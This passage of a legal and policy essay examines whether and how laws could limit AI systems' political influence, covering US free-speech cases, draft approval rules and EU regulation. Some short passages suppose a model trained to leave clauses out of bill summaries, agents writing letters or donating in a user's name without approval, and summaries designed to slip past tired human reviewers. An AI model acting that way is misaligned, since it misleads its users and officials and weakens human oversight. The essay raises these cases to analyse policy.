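Chatbots' answers about elections are often incomplete. CyberScoop reported on a 2026 test in which chatbots linked to a state's election website less than 40% of the time, although the researchers considered that link the most useful thing an answer could include. The chatbots also sometimes named only the Republican and Democratic candidates when others were running. A voter who relied on such an answer would not know she could vote for a small party, though probably no developer intended to harm those parties. The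 test measured the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's vote.

American law does little to restrict this kind of influence. No federal statute forbids a chatbot to recommend a candidate, and Brazil is unusual in banning such recommendations. If a developer secretly steered its chatbot towards a candidate without consulting the campaign, the money it spent doing so would probably count as independent spending, which *Citizens United* protects. If the campaign had asked for the steering, the spending might be an illegal corporate contribution. An unintended political bias breaks no campaign finance rule, because nobody has spent anything to influence the election.

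### Advice to politicians

An AI system might influence politics more through one legislator than through thousands of voters. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it became law. Rosário had chosen the aim, so ChatGPT worked mostly as a tool, but it also suggested details he had not asked for, including a deadline for the city to replace a meter.

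Other politicians use AI for advice as well as drafting. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and a French competitor, Le Chat, for a second opinion. *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In Washington State, local journalists obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Staff there had used ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents, so the same model could now write both a resident's letter and the city's reply.

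The risk comes mostly from what officials don't check. Suppose a legislator's aide asks a model to summarize a 400-page bill the night before a vote, and the summary leaves out a clause that limits lawsuits against AI developers. The legislator votes for the bill without knowing about the clause. A developer that trained its model to leave out such clauses would have a very cheap way to lobby. An honest mistake by the model is much more likely, but it would have the same effect on the vote. The mistake could also spread, because many offices use the same few products. In September 2025, the House of Representatives announced that it would give thousands of its staff access to Microsoft's Copilot.

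Experiments suggest that biased software can affect this kind of work, though the participants were not politicians. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one answer argued for it more often, and their own opinions moved towards it in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Republicans and Democrats to divide a city's budget between police, schools, veterans and welfare, as a mayor might. Those who discussed it with a politically biased model moved their budgets towards the model's politics, even when the model disagreed with their own party.

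But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. A real mayor has a finance department, a council, previous budgets and voters who will complain if she closes a school. She may also know the subject well enough to notice a slanted answer. But she may be busier than someone in an experiment and ask for advice every day. Nobody appears to have measured how often advice from an AI system changes what an elected official does. Most published cases come from officials who volunteered the information or whose records journalists obtained.

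There is little law on officials consulting chatbots, just as there is little evidence about it. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to open most meetings of their outside advisory committees to the public, and requires those committees to have a fair balance of views. The act was written for groups of people, so it presumably doesn't cover an official who asks a chatbot the same questions. Lobbying law doesn't cover these conversations either, because the official started the conversation and nobody was paid to contact her. People can obtain some of the conversations afterwards through public records laws, as they did in Everett and Bellingham, but Congress exempted itself from the federal one.

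## Would a ban be compatible with freedom of speech?

AI systems influence voters and officials mostly through words, so a law against that influence could also restrict what people write and read. In the United States, the First Amendment makes such a law harder to defend than in most other democracies. No American court appears to have ruled on a ban on political activity by AI systems. The best guides are a few recent cases about chatbots, social media feeds and election deepfakes, and a debate among law professors about whose speech AI output is.

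### Whose rights are at stake?

The letter that the Ohio user's agent sent could involve the rights of the agent, the user, the company that developed the model, and the representative who received the letter.

An AI agent has no rights under current law. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, points out that most people have no First Amendment rights either, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution does not protect foreigners abroad. It does not protect animals either. In 1983 a federal appeals court remarked that a talking cat could not rely on the Bill of Rights because it was not a "person".

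A chatbot's user has a right to speak and to use technology to do so. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) compares generative AI with the printing press and the video camera. Several appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, partly because people can then show the film to others. A chatbot that drafts a letter likewise helps its user to speak.

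The developer's free speech claim resembles a newspaper's. A newspaper hires reporters and sets policies for them, while a developer chooses training data and adjusts the model's answers. Those answers may therefore express some of the developer's judgments. Volokh and his co-authors find this claim hard to assess because engineers often cannot predict what a model will write.

Opponents of a ban think the listener has the strongest claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, whether or not the foreign governments that sent the mail had any. Readers also have a right to read Aristotle, though the dead have no constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, people may have a right to read what an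 AI system writes even if the system has no right to write it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) agrees that the effect on the reader matters more than the text's source.

### The case against protection

Peter Salib, who co-wrote the proposal to give AI systems property rights, thinks AI output is nobody's protected speech. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and it wrote one that mentioned cream. The traditional recipe has no cream, but Salib says he made no mistake, because the poem wasn't his speech. He says it would become his speech if he read it, liked it and chanted it in the street.

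Salib doesn't think the output is the developer's speech either. A general-purpose model can express almost any opinion, including many that its developer would reject. He compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children.

Salib accepts that people have an interest in reading AI output, but he thinks the law protects this interest only weakly when the speaker has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had barred from the country. The Supreme Court sided with the government because the government had a legitimate reason for excluding him. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. Salib concludes that the government can restrict AI output if it has a genuine and legitimate reason.

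However, judges usually defer to officials about borders and prisons, so these cases may not apply to someone at home asking a chatbot about a tax bill. Salib answers part of this objection with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), where the Court strongly protected a foreign union organizer facing deportation. The organizer had speech rights because he was already in the United States, which suggests that the speaker's rights mattered more than the immigration setting. But Salib also has to explain *Lamont* as a privacy case, although the Court based it on the right to receive mail. Volokh and his co-authors have the better argument on listeners' rights.

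The disagreement matters less for a ban on political acts than for other rules on AI. Volokh and his co-authors accept that *Bluman*, the case on foreign campaign money, rests on special rules about foreigners' part in elections. Listeners' rights therefore don't give everyone a right to pay for campaigning. Salib accepts that a user who reads an AI system's text and adopts it is speaking for herself. Both sides would protect the Ohio user's letter if she had read it and chosen to send it.

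Megan Iorio of EPIC, a privacy group, also rejected both extremes at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do is expressive and some is not. She thinks the greatest danger is that officials will try to control which viewpoints people get from AI. A vaguely worded ban on political activity by AI systems could give them a chance to do so.

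### What courts have said so far

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove and rank posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority of the justices said that a company makes protected editorial choices when it applies its own content standards to a feed.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that majority and wrote separately about AI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, she thought the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts promoting a particular candidate, even if they build an algorithm to find the posts and nobody checks most of the deletions. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is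 hateful. The Nation (2024) reports that she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice at all. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Barrett was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full, so her doubts could decide a future case.

Barrett's distinction would also apply to delegated donations. A user who tells an agent to split $100 among candidates who support a particular bill has made a choice for the software to carry out, but one who says "give $100 to whoever you think I would like" has left the expressive choice to the software.

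Some lower courts have since read *Moody* narrowly. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes rulings against Meta and TikTok in which judges noted that the Supreme Court had not decided whether the First Amendment covers algorithms that simply respond to users' behaviour. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling it covers, reports that a federal court in San Jose went further in August 2026 by treating blocking speech as protected but recommending it as unprotected. If other courts agree, a developer will find it hard to claim that its agent's choice of candidates is the company's own editorial judgment.

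In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers" (Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center.

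Conway said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, so she could have changed her mind after hearing evidence. She declined to send the question to an appeals court, and the parties settled in January 2026. OpenAI is now making the First Amendment argument in a federal case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack disputes that defence, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

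The most relevant ruling on elections is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign video in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed AB 2839, a law against deceptive digital media about candidates and elections, and Judge John Mendez struck it down. He objected that the law punished media likely to harm a candidate but not equally false media that helped one, and that it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than people like Kohls.

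Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice had urged people not to vote. But he thought the state could have protected elections while restricting less speech. It could have banned only false statements about matters such as when and where to vote, let only harmed candidates sue, or paid to educate the public about AI.

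A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove such material. According to Legal Newsline, Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's March 2026 brief concerns the takedown law, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

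### A ban on AI systems' own money

American courts review some laws much more strictly than others. For ordinary economic rules, they ask only whether the legislature had a rational reason. For rules about how or where people speak, such as noise limits, they apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires the government to show an important interest and leave people other good ways to communicate. Rules that depend on what people say usually face *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Courts apply a separate intermediate test to limits on campaign contributions.

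A law that stopped AI systems from controlling any money would be an economic rule. It wouldn't mention politics, and a court would probably uphold it if the legislature gave a sensible reason, such as preventing fraud.

A law that stopped AI systems only from spending their own money on elections would be somewhat more likely to be struck down. Its ban on contributions should still survive, because an AI system could offer a candidate money in exchange for legal rights, which is the kind of bargain contribution limits exist to prevent. The Supreme Court also upheld the ban on corporate contributions in 2003.

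An AI system that buys $50,000 of advertisements from its own wallet is a harder case, because voters may have a right to see the advertisements even though the system has no right to run them. If Salib is right, the government needs only a legitimate reason to stop them, and the lack of anyone to hold responsible would be enough. If a court instead applied strict scrutiny on the voters' behalf, the government would have to argue that the reasoning in *Bluman* about foreigners also applies to software. It could add that voters would lose little, because any American who agreed with the advertisements could pay for them. This part of the ban would probably survive too, but that is less certain.

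If the law also covered AI-run companies, it would face an objection based on *Citizens United*. Salib argues that companies have speech rights only because the people in them do. In *Citizens United*, the Court described corporations as "associations of citizens", and in 2020 it held that American charities' foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights. Quill has no members, so on this view it has no speech rights. But the Court has also protected companies' speech for the benefit of the people who hear it, as in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), which struck down limits on company spending in referendums. A company with human owners would have a stronger claim than Quill, especially if an owner had approved the spending.

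### A ban on agents acting without approval

Another version of the ban would forbid an agent from making political donations or writing to officials for its user unless the user approved each donation or letter. This version carries greater legal risk because it would restrict people with full First Amendment rights, but they could still say anything they liked and give to any candidate within the usual limits.

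A court would probably uphold the approval rule for donations. The government could argue that approval shows the gift is really the donor's and makes it harder to hide a straw donor. The burden is small because confirming a $50 donation would take only a few seconds. The Court struck down a ban on children's donations in *McConnell*, but that case is less of an obstacle because the ban stopped children from giving at all. A user might object that people can set up a monthly donation once and forget about it, but those donors have at least chosen the candidate.

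Letters are more difficult because a rule that applied only to political letters would depend on their subject. Mendez treated AB 2839 as a content-based law partly for this reason, and so applied strict scrutiny. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, emphasizes that courts treat such laws differently from rules that ignore content. A law requiring people to approve every email an agent sends would probably receive intermediate scrutiny, but it would also cover routine messages, such as those to a dentist.

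The rule would also be hard to defend against users who had given their agents clear instructions. Suppose the Ohio user had told her agent to write in support of every bill that limits rents. Barrett's reasoning suggests that the First Amendment might protect her decision even if she never read the letters. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to collect signatures for ballot petitions. The state argued that campaigners could use volunteers, but the Court held that they also had a right to choose the most effective way to make their case. A user could claim the same right to use an agent that works unattended.

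The government has a much stronger case when the user gave no instruction, as in the original example. She did not decide to write to anyone, and under Salib's theory she never adopted the words. A ban limited to letters that users did not request would barely restrict her speech, and it would protect her from an agent that used her name without permission.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, although it can be difficult to work out which person, Techdirt reports. The decision interprets one statute and does not concern speech, but it suggests that judges will look for a human behind an agent's acts. That would help a user who said the letter was hers.

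A rule requiring approval would also slow mass campaigns without much affecting ordinary users. At five seconds each, approving ten thousand letters would take one person nearly fourteen hours, while a constituent who sends one a month would spend a minute a year. This difference would help the government show that the rule suits its purpose.

### A ban on AI-written political messages

The broadest version would forbid people to send or publish political messages that an AI system wrote. It would apply to a constituent who asks a chatbot to tidy up her letter and to a campaign with two volunteers that uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet. Courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny and strike the ban down.

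Scholars disagree about whether a model's output is always speech, but that dispute would not help the government defend a ban. Salib would treat a letter that a user had read and sent as her own speech, and Volokh and his co-authors would also protect her choice to use a model to write it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) doubts that models' output is always speech, but still concludes that people keep their rights when they use a model to amplify their own message.

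*Kohls* also suggests that a court would strike down this ban. California tried to ban only deceptive media and still lost, whereas this ban would cover true statements too. A court could easily name less restrictive measures, such as punishing people who send letters under false names. It might also reject a requirement to label every AI-written message. Mendez rejected California's labelling rule for parodies because a large disclaimer would "kill the joke". A short label on a serious advertisement would be easier to defend, and Volokh and his co-authors acknowledge that some disclosure rules for AI may be constitutional.

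California's new rule on public comments at local government meetings is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge because it applies in a setting that officials already control. Courts let councils decide who may speak and for how long, if the rules are reasonable and don't favour a viewpoint. The rule also appears to let residents get help from a chatbot.

### Human rights law outside the United States

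Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information and ideas. A government may restrict this freedom by law if the restriction serves a recognized aim, such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society. Both people and companies can bring claims to the European Court of Human Rights, so an AI-run company might be able to, but an AI system could not.

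The European Court of Human Rights has accepted some bans that American judges would probably reject. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The ban kept rich groups from dominating the airwaves, and campaigners could still advertise in newspapers and online. The majority also accepted that a state may choose a general rule over case-by-case decisions, even if the rule is hard on some groups that pose no danger. Supporters of a general rule for AI systems could rely on that reasoning.

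But the Court has not accepted every limit on political spending. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), it ruled against a £5 limit on what people other than candidates could spend to promote a candidate to local voters. An anti-abortion campaigner had distributed leaflets about candidates' views, and the limit left her no realistic way to tell voters about those views before the election. A ban on AI systems' own advertising would leave people every means of communication they have now, but a ban on AI-written messages would be closer to the limit in *Bowman*, especially for people who can't write well without help.

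A lobbying bill in Argentina shows how a rule against undue influence can restrict ordinary political activity. President Milei's government introduced it on May 23, 2026, shortly before its bill on automated companies. According to Human Rights Watch, people and organizations would have to register before trying to influence national policy and report each contact with officials within five days. Officials could not talk to anyone unregistered, even in a chance encounter. The executive branch would run the register and could turn applicants away. Unauthorized lobbying could lead to two years in prison.

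Human Rights Watch supports regulating lobbying but thinks the bill would shut many civil society groups out of policymaking. It relies on the American Convention on Human Rights and the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both require Argentina to define any restrictions on expression and association clearly and show that they are necessary and proportionate.

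Human Rights Watch does not discuss AI, but its objections would apply to a badly drafted ban on AI lobbying. The Argentine bill covers "any communication" that aims to influence public policy. If a ban kept AI systems from taking part in any such communication, a tenants' group with no paid staff could break the law by asking a chatbot to summarize a housing bill before a meeting, while a business association could hire people to do that work. Human Rights Watch notes that some countries exempt activists from lobbying rules or adjust the rules to the risks of different kinds of lobbying. Legislators could similarly limit the ban to agents that contact officials without a person's instruction, which would leave the tenants' group free to use its chatbot.

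## Where could the line be drawn?

A ban on political activity by AI systems could range from a narrow rule about software with its own money to a broad rule about AI-written advocacy. The wording of a sentence or two in the statute would determine whether the Ohio user's agent may donate her $50 and whether a tenants' group may ask a chatbot about a housing bill.

### Four candidate rules

These four rules are illustrations and don't come from any bill:

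- **A, the own-resources rule.** No AI system may vote in an election or referendum, or hold or spend resources of its own to influence an election or a government decision.
- **B, the approval rule.** Rule A applies. In addition, no AI system may make a political payment or contact a public official for anyone unless a named human being has approved that payment or contact.
- **C, the participation rule.** No AI system may direct, control or take part in anyone's decision about political spending or lobbying.
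- **D, the advocacy rule.** No AI system may produce or send a message that supports or opposes a candidate, party, ballot measure or bill.

Resources count as an AI system's "own" if the system controls them and no human has made or delegated the decision to spend them. The participation rule copies the federal rule that bars foreigners from taking part in decisions about election money. The table applies each rule separately to eight cases.

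| Case | A: own resources | B: approval | C: participation | D: advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constituent runs a spelling check on her letter to a legislator | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear if the software rewrites sentences |
| A blind voter uses software that reads text aloud | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for a ballot, unclear for a campaign leaflet |
| An agent gives $20 a month to a candidate its user named | Allowed | Depends on whether one approval covers every month | Allowed | Allowed |
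| An agent chooses candidates within a $100 budget | Allowed | Banned unless a human approves each gift | Banned | Allowed |
| A campaign runs an advertisement that a model made | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if staff decide where and when to run it | Banned |
| An advocacy group's software sends comments in residents' names | Allowed | Banned unless a human approves each comment | Banned if the software decides whom to contact or what to ask for | Banned |
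| A chatbot tells a user whom to vote for | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| An AI-run company gives to a super PAC | Banned only if "its own" includes a company's money | Banned unless a human approves the gift | Banned | Allowed |

### Where the rules differ

The own-resources rule would not restrict ordinary users, and it would need no exceptions for spelling checkers or reading aids. Of the eight cases, it could affect only the AI-run company's gift. It would change very little in 2026, because the agents on sale spend their users' money.

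The approval and participation rules differ most over the agent with a budget. Suppose a user gives her agent $100 for candidates who want to limit rents, and it proposes giving $25 to each of four candidates. She reads the list, drops one name and approves the rest. This is legal under the approval rule but illegal under the participation rule, because the agent helped her decide. People who worry about hidden control have a reason to prefer the participation rule, since she never saw the candidates that the agent left out. But the same rule would let her ask a chatbot whom to vote for, because a vote is neither spending nor lobbying, and it is hard to see why the law should restrict a chatbot's advice about donations but not about votes.

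The approval rule also deals more simply with Quill, the AI-run company. Under the own-resources rule, a lawyer would argue that the $2 million belonged to Quill, not to the AI system. Legislators could add "or of a company it controls", but investigators would then have to prove control. Under the approval rule, they would only need to ask who had approved the payment. But Quill could hire someone to approve whatever the model proposed, and the gift would then be legal even though the model had in effect made the decision. Hiring an approver would not help Quill under the participation rule.

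For comment campaigns, it matters which human approves the comments. Planning Magazine reports that the Los Angeles air quality agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders to check the 20,000 CiviClick comments. Only five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. The agency told GovTech that five replies were too few for a definite conclusion.

The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area. A business-backed coalition used a platform called Speak4 to email the air district's board, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent. The Sierra Club is not neutral, since it supported the air quality rules in Los Angeles.

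As worded above, the approval rule would not stop this, because a consultant could give their own name and approve all 20,000 comments. The rule would have to require approval from the person whose name is on the message or whose money pays for the gift. Asking that person beforehand would also work better than writing to them later, when 97% may not reply.

The advocacy rule is the broadest restriction on speech, but it does not cover money. Quill could fund a super PAC as long as people wrote its advertisements. The rule would also need a long list of exceptions, starting with spelling checkers, translation and software that reads a leaflet to a blind voter. Campaigns could argue about each exception, so the rule would no longer be a bright line.

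### AI-made campaign advertisements

The advocacy rule would affect campaign advertising most. By May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, as it reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) put the count at 220 in October.

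After the election, Deck reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 promoting such ads in 2024.

These totals measure what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, and people decided to spend that money. The own-resources and approval rules would therefore affect none of this spending. The participation rule would affect it only where software chose the audience or the budget, as software usually does on the large online platforms.

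AI use is higher than the counts show. The Wesleyan researchers looked for disclaimers, news reports and visual signs of AI, so they would probably have missed advertisements that used a model only to write the script. Officials enforcing the advocacy rule would have the same difficulty.

According to Deck, Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the AI-made advertisements. In 2026 the advocacy rule would therefore have mostly affected Republicans, giving their legislators good reason to vote against it. The imbalance may not last, since Democrats can use the same software. Campaigns might also lose interest in AI-made advertisements without a ban. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that they can backfire on the candidate they support.

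Texas has a much narrower ban, which covers political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election. But a group called Citizens for Sanity published AI-made ads about the state's Senate race months before the vote. By late June, the ads had appeared about 1.4 million times on Facebook, PolitiFact reports. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would be done before the 30 days began.

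### What counts as approval?

The approval rule depends on what "approved" means, because one tap can approve a single donation or a thousand. Donors already approve donations in bulk. The Federal Election Commission's *Legislative Recommendations* (2023) describe people who divide one gift among so many recipients that some get less than a dollar. The number of transactions reported to the FEC rose by more than 400% between 2016 and 2020, and the agency attributes over 80% of the increase to the intermediaries that pass on such gifts.

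Some donors have approved payments without noticing, because campaigns in both parties have used pre-ticked boxes that turn a single donation into a recurring one. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Campaign Fundraising Tactic Enters Congressional Spotlight* reports that the FEC asked Congress to stop this in 2021, because people kept contacting the agency about charges that many of them did not remember authorizing. Rep. Mike Levin (2025) and three colleagues from both parties have reintroduced the Uncheck the Box Act, which would require affirmative consent. Failing to untick a box would not count as consent, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

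That would help donors who did nothing. More often, though, users of AI agents tap "approve" on requests they no longer read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, an ordinary approval request was replaced with one to run a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to show that human approval works badly. The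 testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this "approval fatigue" is a predictable result of how agents work, because actions arrive faster than users can review them. People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, and a user whose agent proposes a candidate will usually see the name before thinking about the race.

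In the study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described approving an agent's actions while caring only whether the final result worked. A programmer can check that by running the program, but a donor has no such test because the payment goes through whether or not the candidate shares her views.

Asking for approval more often may therefore make each approval less meaningful. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the gap must be because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command. Still, the difference suggests that a donor would look harder at one short list of candidates and amounts than at forty separate requests. "Approval of each gift" should require that she see every gift, but allow her to approve them together.

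Payment systems can already record what a user approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, has two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the final purchase and approves it. In the autonomous mode, the user approves limits in advance. The agent later chooses a purchase within them and signs for it with its own digital key. Both modes leave signed records that can serve as evidence in a dispute. A legislature could allow political payments only in the direct mode, perhaps with an exception for regular gifts to one named candidate.

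The standard also requires ordinary software, without a language model, to show the user what she is approving, because an agent could describe a gift misleadingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to design harmless-looking summaries for tired reviewers. The document also describes stronger controls than a tap. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, made users watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's agent software can hand a task back so that a person changes the details before it continues.

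A minimum legal definition of approval might have four parts:

1. The person whose money or name the agent will use gives the approval.
2. Ordinary software first shows that person each recipient and amount, or the full text of the message.
3. The person takes a positive step, such as typing the amount. Silence and boxes ticked in advance don't count.
4. One approval covers at most ten recipients, or up to a year of regular payments to one recipient.

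The numbers in the last part are arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but they would be easy to check. The $20 monthly gift would be legal for a year at a time, and so would the $100 budget if the user saw the list first. The Ohio user's donation would be illegal. A user who wanted an agent to write to all 535 members of Congress would have to give 54 approvals.

None of this would guarantee that donors think about their choices. The FEC requires children's gifts to be "knowing and voluntary". A similar test would come closer, but officials would have to apply it one donor at a time.

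### Labels, disclosure and volume limits

Most state legislators who have acted on AI in campaigns have chosen labels. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common kind requires a disclaimer that viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have similar rules. Labels appeal to people who want voters to know when campaigns use AI but don't want to stop campaigns from using it.

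Most AI-made advertisements so far don't carry an AI disclaimer. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* found disclaimers on 48% of those it had tracked by May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% had none by October. Many of the advertisements without disclaimers were probably legal, because no federal law requires an AI disclaimer and many state laws cover only deepfakes.

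Oregon is now testing its two-year-old disclosure law. The public broadcaster OPB (2026) reports that state officials are investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress in May, over AI-made videos he posted on social media. Even if everyone obeyed such a law, viewers would learn only how a campaign made its advertisement. A label cannot show who decided to run the advertisement, and labelling has no obvious use for a donation.

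Tom Carroll runs Convos, which sells campaigns software for talking to voters. He wants campaigns to take responsibility for every message sent in their name. In Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, he argues that a complete ban ignores political reality because campaigns will use whatever gives them speed and scale. He wants AI systems to work from approved material, keep records that staff can review and pass unexpected questions to a person. Carroll's company would benefit if campaigns kept using AI, but his proposal addresses the danger of a chatbot telling a voter the wrong place to vote, which labels don't address. It would not help with an AI system that isn't working for a campaign.

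Legislators could require lobbyists to disclose, in the reports they already file, how many messages AI agents sent to officials and what the agents cost. This would suit people who want to know who is behind a campaign but don't want to stop it. The 1938 law on foreign agents takes the same approach. An association that already files reports could comply cheaply. But one that had replaced its lobbyists with software might not have to file at all, so Congress would also need to require registration above some number of messages, such as 1,000 a quarter.

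Volume limits would apply to everyone. A legislature could accept only one message per constituent on each bill, through a form that checks the sender's address. Nobody would have to prove that a machine wrote a message, and a limit that ignores content would be easier to defend under American speech law than the advocacy rule. Officials who receive mass campaigns would benefit most. The Los Angeles agency is considering a related measure, human verification for every comment, according to Planning Magazine. But such checks also discourage people with little time or poor internet access. A limit also wouldn't stop 10,000 agents from each sending one letter for a different user, although those letters would at least come from real constituents.

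### The European Union's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act classes some political AI systems as "high-risk", which means companies may sell them only after a risk assessment. Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III puts in this class any system intended to affect how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. It leaves out software whose output voters don't see directly, such as a program that schedules rallies. The rule is meant to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference", according to the Act's preamble (Holistic AI, *Recital 62*).

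These rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For most systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly. A party that launched a persuasive chatbot in November 2027 could therefore avoid them, though perhaps not for long, because developers update their models often. The Act's separate labelling duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

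The high-risk class in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes chatbots that argue for a candidate, apps that match voters with parties, and software that decides who sees a political advertisement. It excludes software that drafts slogans for party staff to review and software that predicts which past donors will give again. A program that checks the tone of text people have already written could be exempt because it only improves finished human work. The advocacy rule would need a similar exemption for spelling checkers.

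The Commission regards political persuasion as legitimate and wants the software to be safe and trustworthy. It therefore allows, with safeguards, the persuasive chatbot, which the advocacy rule would forbid, and software that chooses a campaign's audience, which the participation rule would forbid. The high-risk class does not deal with lobbying or the source of political money, so it would not cover an agent merely for giving away its user's $50, or Quill for funding a party.

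General-purpose chatbots are the least certain case. Under the draft, they stay outside the class if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about the election. The European Partnership for Democracy, a group that promotes democratic participation, had criticized the Act because so few systems would meet the Act's test of intention. The group's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the draft as broader than expected. The group thinks a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, but says the guidelines don't make this clear. It also wants the class to include software that analyses voters' data when the results feed directly into targeted messages. The Commission is due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

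## How could a ban be enforced?

Seven months before the October 2026 presidential election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organizes elections and judges disputes about them, banned chatbots from advising voters. The rule does not cover AI systems' own money, but it shows what happens when officials try to enforce a short, strict rule against large AI companies.

### Brazil's ban on voting advice

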